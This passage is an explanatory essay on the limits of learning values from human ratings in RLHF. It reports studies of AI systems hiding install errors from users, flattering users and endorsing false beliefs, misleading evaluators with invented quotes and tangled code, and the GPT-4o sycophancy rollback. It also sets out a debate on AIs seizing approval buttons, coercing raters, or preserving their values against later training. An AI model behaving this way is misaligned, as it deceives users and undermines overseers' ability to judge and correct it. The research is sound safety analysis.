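Reversing the signs of both k and r leaves every probability unchanged. Developers get a definite answer because they assume k is positive, meaning that raters tend to choose what they value. This assumption is very reasonable, but it doesn't come from the ratings.

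A cautious policy doesn't avoid this problem either. Any policy must lose at least half of the difference between the best and worst possible results under at least one of R and −R, as with the two worlds in Gaikwad's model. Some other ambiguities in IRL are harmless, such as adding a constant to every reward, and others disappear when researchers observe the person in more situations. More observation can't settle the choice between R and −R, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of the person's behaviour.

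### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

When several theories fit the evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The anti-rational rater seems contrived, so we might expect this rule to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and argue as follows:

1. Any pair that fits the behaviour can generate it, by applying the planner to the reward. The pair therefore can't be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
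2. The rational, anti-rational and indifferent explanations need only a program for the behaviour and a few extra lines, such as "give a reward of 1 for whatever this program does". They are therefore close to the minimum complexity.
3. A sensible account of the person needs more information, because it must state how strong each bias is in each situation.

As an example of such a bias, they cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of the bias would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as irrational, even though cultures disagree about this and individuals change their minds.

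The first two steps are proved for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. The third is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. It matters a lot because, under the standard mathematical version of the preference for simplicity, each extra bit of program length halves an explanation's probability, so a difference of 20 bits means odds of about a million to one. If people's behaviour does come from goals and biases, describing them might be the shortest way to describe the behaviour. The sensible account could then be far more probable than the contrived ones, even though all of them are close to the minimum length.

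The sign problem would remain. Reversing both the reward and the planner in a sensible account makes the program only slightly longer. Simplicity might favour the original by a few bits, but such a small difference is a poor reason to conclude that a rater wants patients to be safe.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, which concern what people want or how they make decisions and can't be supplied by observation. They still hope that a few such assumptions, combined with enough data, will be sufficient.

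### Ignorance that looks like preference

A bad assumption about human rationality can be worse than no assumption. Armstrong (2016) gives an example in *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* of someone held at gunpoint and told to report that they are perfectly happy. A system that assumes people are always rational would conclude that this person enjoys being threatened.

More ordinary mistakes come from misjudging what a person knows. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker player with a strong hand, who can lose only if her opponent holds one unlikely pair of cards. The opponent has been playing very confidently, and she calls the bet. She may want the money and call because her cards make her expect to win, or she may want to flatter her opponent and call because his confidence makes her expect to lose. An observer who is wrong about which outcome she expects will also be wrong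 about which one she wants.

Steinhardt and Evans examine how such errors arise when the model of a person is misspecified, meaning that none of the explanations it allows is true. For example, suppose someone walks to a café that has already closed. A system that assumes they knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk and not a drink. Similarly, a system that assumes raters know about drug interactions would conclude that the rater who approved the warfarin answer isn't worried about bleeding.

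More observations can strengthen the wrong conclusion. In a simulation by Steinhardt and Evans, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it only on the last day. The reward is slightly smaller if she waits, so a perfectly rational person would either do the task on the first day or never do it. One model of her behaviour assumed that she was rational apart from random noise. After she had put the task off for six days, this model assigned a very high probability to her caring less about finishing than about avoiding the work. A second model allowed for hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs, and never assigned a high probability to that conclusion.

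When Alice finally did the task, the simpler model treated the whole sequence as noise and returned roughly to its starting estimate. The richer model did better only because someone had included the right bias among its options.

Training a model to predict behaviour accurately doesn't always favour the right explanation. Suppose someone spends 99 days on boring work to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which they enjoy boring work predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but if it makes two small mistakes about how the person will pursue the goal, its accuracy falls to 98%. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving more weight to predictions closely tied to the person's goals, such as what happens on day 100. This requires the developer to already have some idea of those goals.

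### Raters who see only part of the work

One kind of error is simple enough to analyse fully. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, study raters who see only part of what an AI does, such as a log file. The AI produces a full sequence of events s, and the rater sees an observation O(s). The rater then forms beliefs about what happened. B(s′ | O(s)) is the probability they give to the sequence s′ after seeing that observation, and they judge the work by its average value under those beliefs:

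apparent value of s = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′),

where G(s′) is the true value of s′ to the rater and the sum covers every sequence they consider possible. Their choices then follow the Bradley-Terry model, with apparent values as the scores. Given unlimited comparisons, standard RLHF learns these apparent values, up to an added constant, and trains the AI to do whatever looks best.

In the researchers' main example, an AI installs drivers for a graphics card and then tries to install CUDA, which is software for running calculations on the card. The AI can add a suffix to the command that suppresses error messages. Here is the example with one set of numbers that the researchers tested. The user values the possible results as follows:

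- CUDA installed: 11, whether or not the AI used the suffix
- drivers installed and CUDA not attempted: 1
- drivers installed and a visible CUDA failure: −4
- drivers installed and a hidden CUDA failure: −5.

When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the user thinks it equally likely that the AI hid a failure or never tried. A silent log therefore seems worth (1 − 5)/2 = −2. If installation succeeds half the time, the AI's main options compare like this:

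| What the AI does after installing the drivers | True average value | Apparent average value |
|---|---|---|
| Tries to install CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries to install CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF trains the AI to hide errors, which looks to the user one point better than logging them but is actually half a point worse. RLHF would favour logging only if the user were more than 83% sure that a log showing no errors was hiding a failure. In simulations, the AI's behaviour switched at the threshold the theory predicted.

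A suspicious user creates a different problem. Suppose installation succeeds only 10% of the time and the user is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure. The AI should stop after the drivers, for a value of 1. But stopping produces a silent log, which the user values at 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. Trying to install CUDA and logging any error is worth −2.5, which looks better to the user than silence. RLHF therefore trains the AI to attempt an installation that will probably fail, because the user can see what happened.

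Lang and colleagues give each problem a formal definition. The overestimation error is the amount by which the apparent value exceeds the true value, or zero if it doesn't. The underestimation error is the same thing in the other direction. A policy is then compared with a reference policy, here the one that is truly best:

- **Deceptive inflation:** the average overestimation error is higher, and the policy looks better to the rater.
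- **Overjustification:** the average underestimation error is lower, and the policy is truly worse.

The AI that hides errors shows deceptive inflation, though the definition doesn't require an intent to deceive. The AI that attempts the hopeless installation shows overjustification. The researchers compare this to a PhD student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they have done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

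Their theorem applies when the events fully determine what the rater sees. Suppose a policy is optimal according to RLHF but not in truth, while another is optimal in truth but not according to RLHF. Compared with the truly optimal policy, the one RLHF prefers must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both. The reasoning starts from an identity:

apparent value = true value + overestimation error − underestimation error.

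In some tasks, the policy that looks best to the rater is the best policy. When it isn't, the policy that RLHF prefers has a higher apparent value and a lower true value than the best policy, so its overestimation error must be higher or its underestimation error must be lower. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds whatever the rater believes, but it doesn't determine how large the loss will be.

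### What the rater's beliefs can recover

If the developer knows exactly what the rater believes after each observation, the developer can treat the ratings as judgements of what the rater thought had happened, rather than of what did happen, and work backwards to the true values.

This works only up to what Lang and colleagues call the ambiguity. Let B be the table of the rater's beliefs. If some change to the true values averages to zero under those beliefs after every observation, it won't affect any rating. The ambiguity is the set of all such changes that a reward function could produce, written

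ker B ∩ im Γ.

ker B contains the changes that average to zero, and im Γ contains the values obtainable by adding up rewards over a sequence of states. Unlimited ratings identify the true values, apart from a harmless constant, if and only if zero is the only element in both sets.

In the CUDA example, the user's ratings fit more than one set of values. A successful installation produces the same log with or without the suffix that suppresses errors. If the user thinks the two equally likely, the developer can learn from the ratings only that a success is worth 11 on average. The true values are 11 and 11, but 1 without the suffix and 21 with it would fit just as well. An AI trained on the second pair would hide errors even though the developer had modelled the user's beliefs perfectly.

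The researchers compared standard RLHF with a version that used a correct model of the rater's beliefs in four simulated settings. Standard RLHF chose a suboptimal policy in all four, while the belief-aware version found the best policy in three. In the remaining setting, the example in the table above, the belief-aware version's policy still hid errors. The researchers attribute its success in the suspicious user case to luck, because the ratings left the true values ambiguous there too. They also describe a case where choosing values that fit the ratings leads to a worse policy than ignoring the rater's beliefs.

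In practice, a developer would know the rater's beliefs only roughly. Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. However, the bound on those errors can become large if the rater's beliefs barely distinguish between different outcomes. A bigger problem is that nobody looking at a long log assigns a probability to every possible history of the computer. Lang and colleagues suggest instead modelling what people expect about the features they care about.

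### Beliefs about features

Lang and Forré (2025) develop this idea in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*. They assume that the value of a piece of work is the sum of the strength of each relevant feature multiplied by that feature's worth to the evaluator. The evaluator's score is the same sum, calculated from the features the evaluator believes are present. For example, when raters approved the simulated robot hand that only appeared to grasp an object, the developer should attribute the approval to grasping, because that is what the raters thought they saw.

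Here is a simplified version of one of their examples, with numbers added. An evaluator who scores code values valid code at 5 and a security vulnerability at −10. The developer knows the first value from other samples but doesn't know the second.

| Sample | Actual features | Features the evaluator notices | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Valid, vulnerable | Valid | 5 |
| Y | Valid, vulnerable | Valid, vulnerable | −5 |

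With only sample X, a system that assumes the evaluator notices everything will infer that vulnerabilities don't matter, because vulnerable code scored the same as safe code. A system with the right belief model will infer nothing about vulnerabilities from X. Any value for them fits the score, including a large positive one, so this system could still end up rewarding vulnerable code.

Adding sample Y solves the problem for the system with the belief model. The evaluator noticed the vulnerability in Y and gave it 10 points less than valid code without one, so a vulnerability must be worth −10. For the system that assumes the evaluator notices everything, two samples have identical features but scores of 5 and −5. If it averages the scores, it will estimate that a vulnerability is worth −5, half the true penalty.

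Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when the ratings leave no ambiguity about the value of any piece of work. This holds if every real combination of features can be built by adding and subtracting combinations that the evaluator has believed in at some point. A model can therefore be complete even when evaluators miss many vulnerabilities, provided they notice some and the developer knows which ones they missed. If no evaluator ever notices a certain kind of flaw, modelling their beliefs won't reveal how bad they would think it was.

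The developer can use a larger belief model in place of the evaluator's exact one if it is complete and can represent everything the exact one can, which Lang and Forré call covering. But a larger model allows more explanations of the ratings, so it leaves at least as much ambiguity as the exact one. A belief model can also fit both the evaluator's true values and their ratings and still be useless. Lang and Forré describe one with a single feature, "goodness". To use it, the developer would already have to know how good each piece of work was, which would make the ratings unnecessary.

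Lang and Forré propose getting the features from a capable AI model's internal activity. Earlier research found that many human concepts correspond to directions in a language model's internal activity, so this activity may contain the features people care about. To represent the evaluator's beliefs, a developer could instruct or train the same model to think like a typical human evaluator. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of the proposal, because a model might imitate a person's answers without representing that person's beliefs internally. The paper is theoretical and doesn't test the method.

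### Would modest assumptions be enough?

People routinely infer one another's goals, even from behaviour that includes mistakes. If a neighbour walks to the bus stop and then runs home for their keys, we don't conclude that they wanted to visit the bus stop. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that people often agree in such judgements, and take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions. To correct for raters' errors, a developer might only need to give those assumptions to a machine.

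Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, built a model with a few assumptions of this kind: people plan only a few steps ahead, sometimes make a move they didn't intend, and sometimes confuse their goal with a similar one. In one experiment, 18 people watched animations of a character trying to collect one of three gems in a maze with locked doors. In one animation, the character used a key on the first door to the red gem and then couldn't get the key for the second.

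As soon as the first door opened, the observers and the researchers' new model both correctly inferred that the character wanted the red gem. A standard model, which assumes perfect planning with occasional slips, shifted towards the yellow gem because it was the only one the character could still reach. Across 16 animations, the new model's inferences correlated at 0.87 with people's average judgements. In a second experiment, the new model and the observers both inferred that someone who had stacked lettered blocks to spell "paer" was trying to spell "pear".

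This is good evidence that a short list of assumptions can capture how people interpret mistakes they can see. But the observers chose from only three gems or five words, and the researchers tuned the model to match their judgements. The observers also saw the whole maze, including the key that the character had neglected. Someone who doesn't know that warfarin and ibuprofen interact won't see any mistake in the rater's approval, however good they are at reading other people's intentions.

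A language model may be better placed than a human observer to identify raters' errors, because it can learn about drug interactions from pharmacology texts and common biases from psychology papers, without relying on the ratings. A developer could ask it what a rater probably overlooked. This would avoid having to list every human bias, though getting a model to report what it knows is a separate problem. The approach is weaker for errors that people haven't recognised. If nearly everyone makes a certain mistake and nobody has written about it, the model's training text will contain many examples of the mistake but no explanation that it is wrong.

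Some of the assumptions behind a correction can be tested with other evidence. A developer can ask raters whether they knew about the interaction, or compare their ratings with known answers, as Ghasemi and Crowley did. Other assumptions can't be tested by observing behaviour, such as the assumption that a rater's verdict after learning the facts is the one that counts. Asking the rater which verdict counts only produces more behaviour to interpret. Few people would dispute this assumption in the warfarin case, and nobody designing a chatbot seriously worries that its raters are anti-rational. In practice, the harder problem is usually measuring how large a particular bias is on a particular kind of work.

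Suppose a developer has 200 essays of known quality and finds that raters give the confident ones 10 points too many. Subtracting 10 points from other confident essays assumes that the bias is the same for them. If those essays are on technical subjects that the raters know less about, confidence might add 25 points, and the corrected ratings would still be 15 points too high. The developer could measure the bias on technical essays separately, but would need someone who can judge them accurately. A fixed penalty for answers that agree with the user also assumes that the bias is the same across answers.

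## What does training do to an error that raters share?

After a developer corrects for the biases they know about, some answers will probably still score too high. Even if the average excess is tiny across the answers the model gave before training, it can grow during training, because answers that raters like become more common, including the ones they like by mistake.

Suppose a model's possible answers to a question are all equally good, but one in a hundred contains an invented statistic. The statistic impresses raters, who give that answer 3 points too many. The average answer therefore scores only 0.03 points too high. RLHF multiplies each answer's starting probability by an exponential of its reward, so the answers with invented statistics gain on the rest:

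| Optimisation pressure (β) | Answers with an invented statistic | Average excess score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 1% | 0.03 |
| 1 | 17% | 0.51 |
| 2 | 80% | 2.41 |

Here β measures how strongly training pushes towards a high score. It is 1 divided by the β in the earlier formula for RLHF, which was the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model.

The raters make the same errors in every row. The average error grows because the model gives more of the answers they misjudge. The average can never exceed 3 points, the largest error on any single answer, so the damage depends mainly on the raters' worst errors among the answers the model can find.

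Best-of-n sampling has a similar effect without further training. If the model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the highest-scoring one, that answer has a 63% chance of containing an invented statistic. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on over-optimisation, this kind of selection favoured answers that the reward model overrated. Here the reward model predicts the raters perfectly, so selection favours answers that the raters themselves overrate.

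### When a behaviour becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens to an AI's habit of endorsing a user's false belief. They start from the ideal result of RLHF:

trained probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(βr(x, y)) / Z.

As before, x is the prompt, y is an answer and r is its reward. Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers. Now let g be a number that records some behaviour, such as 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects them. The formula implies that

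change in the average of g = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance across the starting model's answers. Training makes a behaviour more common if and only if this covariance is positive, meaning that answers that show the behaviour get more weight on average than answers that don't.

In one of the study's prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think it can. It can't. Suppose the model has only two answers, one that agrees and one that corrects the user, and it agrees 20% of the time. Raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, agreement then earns ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.2 more reward than correction. With β = 5, the calculation goes as follows:

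1. The agreeing answer gets a weight of e^(5 × 0.2) ≈ 2.73, and the correcting answer gets a weight of 1.
2. Z is 0.2 × 2.73 + 0.8 × 1 ≈ 1.35.
3. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.73 − 1) ≈ 0.28.
4. Agreement rises by 0.28/1.35 ≈ 0.21, from 20% to about 41%.

Harder training takes it further, and a slight preference in the other direction has the opposite effect:

| β | Agreement if 55% of raters prefer it | Agreement if 45% of raters prefer it |
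|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 23% | 17% |
| 5 | 41% | 8% |
| 10 | 65% | 3% |
| 20 | 93% | 0.4% |

A ten-point difference in the raters' preferences decides whether the trained model almost always misleads this user or almost never does.

The amplification also depends on the starting model. For a yes-or-no behaviour with starting probability p, the covariance contains the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero if the model almost never agrees with false beliefs. Shapira and colleagues say this effectively eliminates the amplification. That is true of moderate training, but in this example a model that initially agrees 0.1% of the time would still reach 5% at β = 20.

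With more than two answers, the direction of the change can depend on how strongly the developer trains the model. Weak training favors the type of answer with the higher average reward, while strong training favors the type that includes the few highest rewards. Suppose the model agrees half the time, and every agreeing answer scores 1. Of the correcting answers, 99% score 0 and the other 1% are explained so well that they score 3. Agreement rises to 70% at β = 1 but falls to 20% at β = 3, because most of the model's answers are then the high-scoring corrections. The reverse can happen if a few agreeing answers are exceptionally persuasive.

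### Which preferences produce a biased reward

The reward comes from people's comparisons, so Shapira and colleagues also ask which preferences make it favour agreement. They look at mixed pairs, each with one agreeing answer and one correcting answer. If P is the probability that a rater prefers the agreeing answer, then

mixed-pair bias = average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over all mixed pairs.

The muscle example has one such pair, with a bias of 0.2. The researchers prove that if the Bradley-Terry model describes the raters correctly, the learned reward for agreement exceeds the reward for correction by exactly this amount on average.

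The proof assumes unlimited preference data and a reward model flexible enough to fit any pattern of scores. These assumptions eliminate random error, so any remaining bias comes from the raters' shared preferences.

The bias can also be negative even when raters usually prefer agreement. Suppose 90% of the agreeing answers are plausible and beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreement wins about 54% of comparisons overall, but the mixed-pair bias is about −0.09 because the large losses outweigh the narrow wins.

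This result should not be reassuring, because the sign of the bias predicts only the effect of very weak training (β below about 0.1 in this example). At β = 1, a model that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 25% of the time afterward, because training discards the absurd answers and keeps the plausible ones. Shapira and colleagues state the restriction to weak training, but a developer who used the statistic to audit preference data could easily forget it.

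Raters may favour agreement with a false belief because they like answers that seem supportive, or because they hold the same belief themselves. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers. If so, using separate raters should produce less sycophantic models, but the researchers did not test this.

### How often reward models favour agreement

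To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added pressure from the user to factual questions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, and in others the user said the model's first answer seemed wrong and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers after being told to support the user and 64 after being told to be accurate. Publicly available reward models trained on human comparisons then scored all 128.

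The agreeing answers had a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and the reward models favoured correction on the rest. The proportion was similar for three reward models ranging from about 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, so the larger ones were no better in this respect.

The researchers then divided the prompts into those two groups and applied best-of-n sampling to a different language model. As n increased, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. The theory predicts this result, but the test was not very demanding, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. The result does show that a bias measured on one model's answers carries over to another's. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it.

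The 30–40% figure is less certain than it looks. The two sets of answers came from different instructions, so they may have differed in warmth or assertiveness as well as agreement, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. Some prompts also had no false belief to correct, such as one in which the user asks for the model's favourite colour and suggests blue.

The experiment didn't measure human preferences on these prompts. A reward model can favour agreement because its raters did, or because it learned a cruder rule than the one they followed. The theory covers the first case, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the bias comes from each.

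### A penalty for agreeing

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction. On prompts that contain a false belief, the developer subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of every answer that endorses it. The smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative,

where m₁ is the average of e^(βr) over the agreeing answers and m₀ is the average over the correcting ones. In the muscle example, λ is 0.2, exactly the advantage that raters gave to agreement. The two answers then earn the same reward, and the model goes on agreeing 20% of the time. Of all the trained models that agree no more often than the starting model did, this one is the closest in KL divergence to what ordinary RLHF would have produced, so the correction gives up as little as possible of what the ratings taught.

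A separate penalty for every prompt would be impractical, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts with false beliefs. It keeps the average rate of agreement constant but lets the rate rise on some prompts and fall on others. Both approaches aim to match the starting model's rate of agreement, so if that model was already sycophantic, the trained one will be too.

To apply the penalty, a developer needs to know whether each answer endorses the user's view and whether that view is false. Another language model could judge endorsement, but people often convey agreement indirectly, through framing or emphasis, and training against an imperfect detector may teach the AI to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer also can't penalise all agreement, since that would punish the AI for telling people they are right when they are. Whether the view is false is easy to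 look up for the muscle question, but not for a user's theory about why their marriage is failing. The penalty would also miss agreement with any false belief that the developer shares.

The researchers did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work in which subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-n sampling. It is not yet known whether the smallest sufficient penalty preserves more of the benefits of RLHF than a cruder one.

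### Misled raters, and a failed replication

If an AI earns higher ratings for a mistake, its work should also become harder for people to judge. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this on two tasks with known answers, using models of about 7 billion parameters. In one task, the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

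The team trained the question-answering model once with a reward model fitted to judgements of similar arguments, and once with a general reward model fitted to users' comparisons of chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for their problem. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study checked programs by writing two or three simple tests. The reward's correlation with human verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between two people (0.63).

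Thirty-five people then judged the answers, with three minutes for each, and ten students with programming experience judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. They did not know whether an output came from before or after training. The false positive rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that they accepted as correct:

| | Questions, specific reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programming |
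|---|---|---|---|
| Change in human approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs written after training (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them, so carelessness doesn't explain the result for programs. The trained model's programs were more tangled and harder to read, but they often passed every test an evaluator tried. In one case, evaluators rejected a clearly written program that passed 58.3% of the full set of tests and accepted a confusing one that passed 26.8%. The question-answering model learned to support wrong answers with invented quotations and more consistent arguments.

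When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded true correctness, the models became more accurate and misled people much less. This suggests that the flawed reward was responsible, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

The study became a well-known example of RLHF misleading people without anyone intending it. But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the question-answering task were never given the passage, so they could judge only whether an argument sounded convincing. The model being trained was given only the beginning of the passage. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 88% of these shortened passages contained too little information to answer the question, so the model could do little except guess and argue well.

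Chandna and colleagues ran the original code with the general reward model and found the same pattern as before: the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly. They then gave both models the whole passage, switched to a newer language model that could read it, and asked that model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so seeing the whole passage accounted for most of the improvement.

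Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately withheld the passage because real raters often have no time to check a long source. That situation is reasonable to simulate, and it resembles the one in Lang and colleagues' theory of deceptive inflation, where raters have only a partial view. But Wen and colleagues had described their method in the paper as standard RLHF and had not mentioned the missing passage. Developers also wouldn't normally train a model on questions the model has no means of answering.

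The replication covered only one of the three settings and included no human evaluators, so nobody knows whether the more accurate model was also more convincing when it was wrong. Chandna and colleagues found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task were cut short, but they did not repeat the training there.

Together, the two studies suggest that a flaw in the reward does most damage when the model has no better way to score well than exploiting it. The general reward model was trained on ordinary human preferences, with whatever biases they contain. Training on those preferences still raised accuracy by 23 points when the model could find the right answer and the reward model could recognise it.

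### The GPT-4o update

Chandna and colleagues accept that AI systems can learn to mislead people in order to please them. They say training on feedback from users, rather than from paid raters, has already caused this in commercial products. The best-documented case of training on user feedback going wrong is the update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, that OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within days.

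OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The updated model had flattered users, but it had also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

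OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

A second account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), gave more detail. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested alone. They included changes to the model's memory of past conversations and the freshness of its data, and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift, because such feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers.

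The tests before release did not stop it. The automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and decided to trust the users' response, a decision it later called wrong. It added sycophancy tests and said that behaviour problems could block future releases, even when user trials looked positive.

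OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs-up data from that of the other changes. The episode is therefore better evidence that the problem was hard to detect than of what caused it. Users' approval was both part of the reward and one of the tests, so a model that had learned to please users would pass. A larger trial would only have confirmed more precisely that people liked the model, as expected from the experiments in which participants rated flattering answers more highly. The warning that OpenAI later wished it had heeded came from expert testers' impressions of the model, not from a measure of users' approval.

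The case also fits the conjecture about people rating answers to their own prompts, since the ChatGPT user who gives a thumbs-up is the one whose belief the model has just endorsed. However, the company recognised the fault within three days and reversed it. An amplified error of this kind does harm, but developers can see it and undo it.

### Slightly wrong, or far off somewhere?

*On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023), a dialogue between alignment researchers Eli Tyre and John Wentworth, discusses whether shared errors could do much worse. Tyre had reread Yudkowsky's claim that an AI that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the people who gave them. He did not see why a reward that was a little wrong in some places would lead to catastrophe, rather than a small loss of value in those places.

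Wentworth replied that calling the problem "bias" is misleading because it suggests the ratings are roughly right. A reward that was roughly right everywhere would be fine. In Wentworth's view, human ratings are extremely far from what people want in many situations, and a powerful optimiser will find those situations.

If ratings are within 10 points of true quality for every essay that anyone could write, the highest-rated essay is at most 20 points worse than the best one, however hard an AI searches for a high rating. The best essay's rating is at most 10 points below its quality, and the highest-rated essay's rating is at least as high as that. The highest-rated essay's quality is in turn at most 10 points below its own rating. An error that is small on average, but not everywhere, gives no such guarantee, as the invented statistics showed.

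Tyre objected that optimising a measure can go wrong in familiar situations. At 20, Tyre tried to maximise the number of pages read each day and drifted towards lighter books. This is consistent with Wentworth's condition, since page counts are a poor guide to the value of easy books, but it shows that a measure may fail badly in very ordinary cases.

How bad the result gets also depends on the kind of error. A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that if a score is true value plus an unrelated error, selecting for extremely high scores can still yield extremely high value, as long as very large errors are rarer than very large values. Another commenter replied that the error and the value are probably related. That seems right when an AI can fool the raters, because the most persuasive false answers combine a large error with low value.

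Wentworth's more worrying claim is that training is likely to favour an AI that pursues high ratings over one that pursues people's happiness. A capable AI would understand both what makes people happy and how its ratings are produced. Whenever making people happy and getting high ratings require different actions in training, pursuing ratings earns more reward. After deployment, with more power, such an AI might control what the raters' cameras see, physically force the raters to press the approval button, or fill the database with approvals.

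Tyre thought that training would teach the AI not to do such things, since raters would strongly disapprove of them in simulated tests. Wentworth answered that an AI which understood its training would avoid them in a simulation because real people outside would mark it down. It would lose that reason once it could control those people. Tyre wondered whether a simpler aversion to hurting people might form before the AI understood how people rated it, and survive. Wentworth expected general intelligence to depend mostly on explicit planning rather than on such instincts. Tyre was not sure, noting that GPT-4 was already fairly general and might well be a collection of overlapping rules of thumb.

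They also discussed raters who know everything. Wentworth agreed that such raters would largely eliminate the problem of biased ratings. But if happy people and high ratings always occurred together in training, even error-free ratings could not determine which of the two the AI ended up pursuing. That would depend on other factors, such as which goal is simpler to learn.

### Does training on a reward produce a system that seeks it?

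Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, rejects the assumption that an AI trained on a reward will try to maximise it. Turner compares reward to a chisel because each reward changes how the AI thinks, and the goals it ends up with depend on all those changes together. For example, a trainer teaching a dog to stand on its hind legs may first reward it for lifting its front paws. Lifted paws aren't the trainer's goal, but the treats build habits that help the dog learn to stand.

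On this view, it matters less that ratings would be absurd in an extreme situation, such as after an AI has seized the approval button. If the AI never seizes the button in training, no reward reinforces doing so. Turner also suggests that an AI that acquires good values early might act to preserve them through later training, though Turner doesn't consider the argument airtight. Mistaken ratings can still do harm, because each one may teach the AI something undesirable.

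The disagreement arises partly because people have different systems in mind. Wentworth notes that Yudkowsky's claim is about an AI that optimises hard for human ratings, not about whether training would produce one. One commenter found Turner's arguments persuasive for systems trained like ChatGPT but not for future ones that learn and plan much more independently.

Turner's objection doesn't undermine the mathematics of amplification, because Shapira and colleagues' formula describes how often a trained model gives each answer, whatever happens inside it. A model can flatter people out of habit, without wanting approval, and the result in the muscle example would be the same. The question-answering experiments and the GPT-4o update also concern behaviour on the kinds of task that training covered, where the worst mistake a model could make was to give a misleading answer.

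None of this evidence tests whether a model comes to pursue ratings as a goal. Best-of-n sampling can't test this because it only selects among answers and leaves the model unchanged. Wen and colleagues trained models that could argue and write code but had no opportunity to tamper with the ratings. Testing Wentworth's prediction would require a model that understands how people rate it and can influence them in a way that never arose in training. If the model did so even when this plainly harmed the people it was meant to help, a habit of giving agreeable answers would be a poor explanation of its behavior.

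## Can a model learn to judge better than the people who rated it?

A language model trains on a great deal of pharmacology text before it trains on human ratings. If it already has a concept of medical accuracy, it might only need to learn from the ratings that this is the concept to apply. It could then reject the answer about warfarin and ibuprofen that its raters approved. This possibility is the most serious challenge to the claim that raters define the specification gap, because the model would be learning the standard the raters were trying to apply instead of their verdicts.

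Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of medical answers and choose the more accurate one 800 times. If the 200 mistakes follow no pattern, the rule "choose the more accurate answer" fits 80% of the choices, and no other rule the model could easily learn fits more. The model will probably learn this rule and then be right far more than 80% of the time. But suppose the raters choose the less accurate answer whenever it is much longer, and only then. The rule "choose the more accurate answer unless the other is much longer" then fits all 1,000 choices, and a model that can learn it will score better in training by doing so.

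So a model might do better than its raters or might copy them, depending partly on how easily it can learn their mistakes.

### Beating the players it learned from

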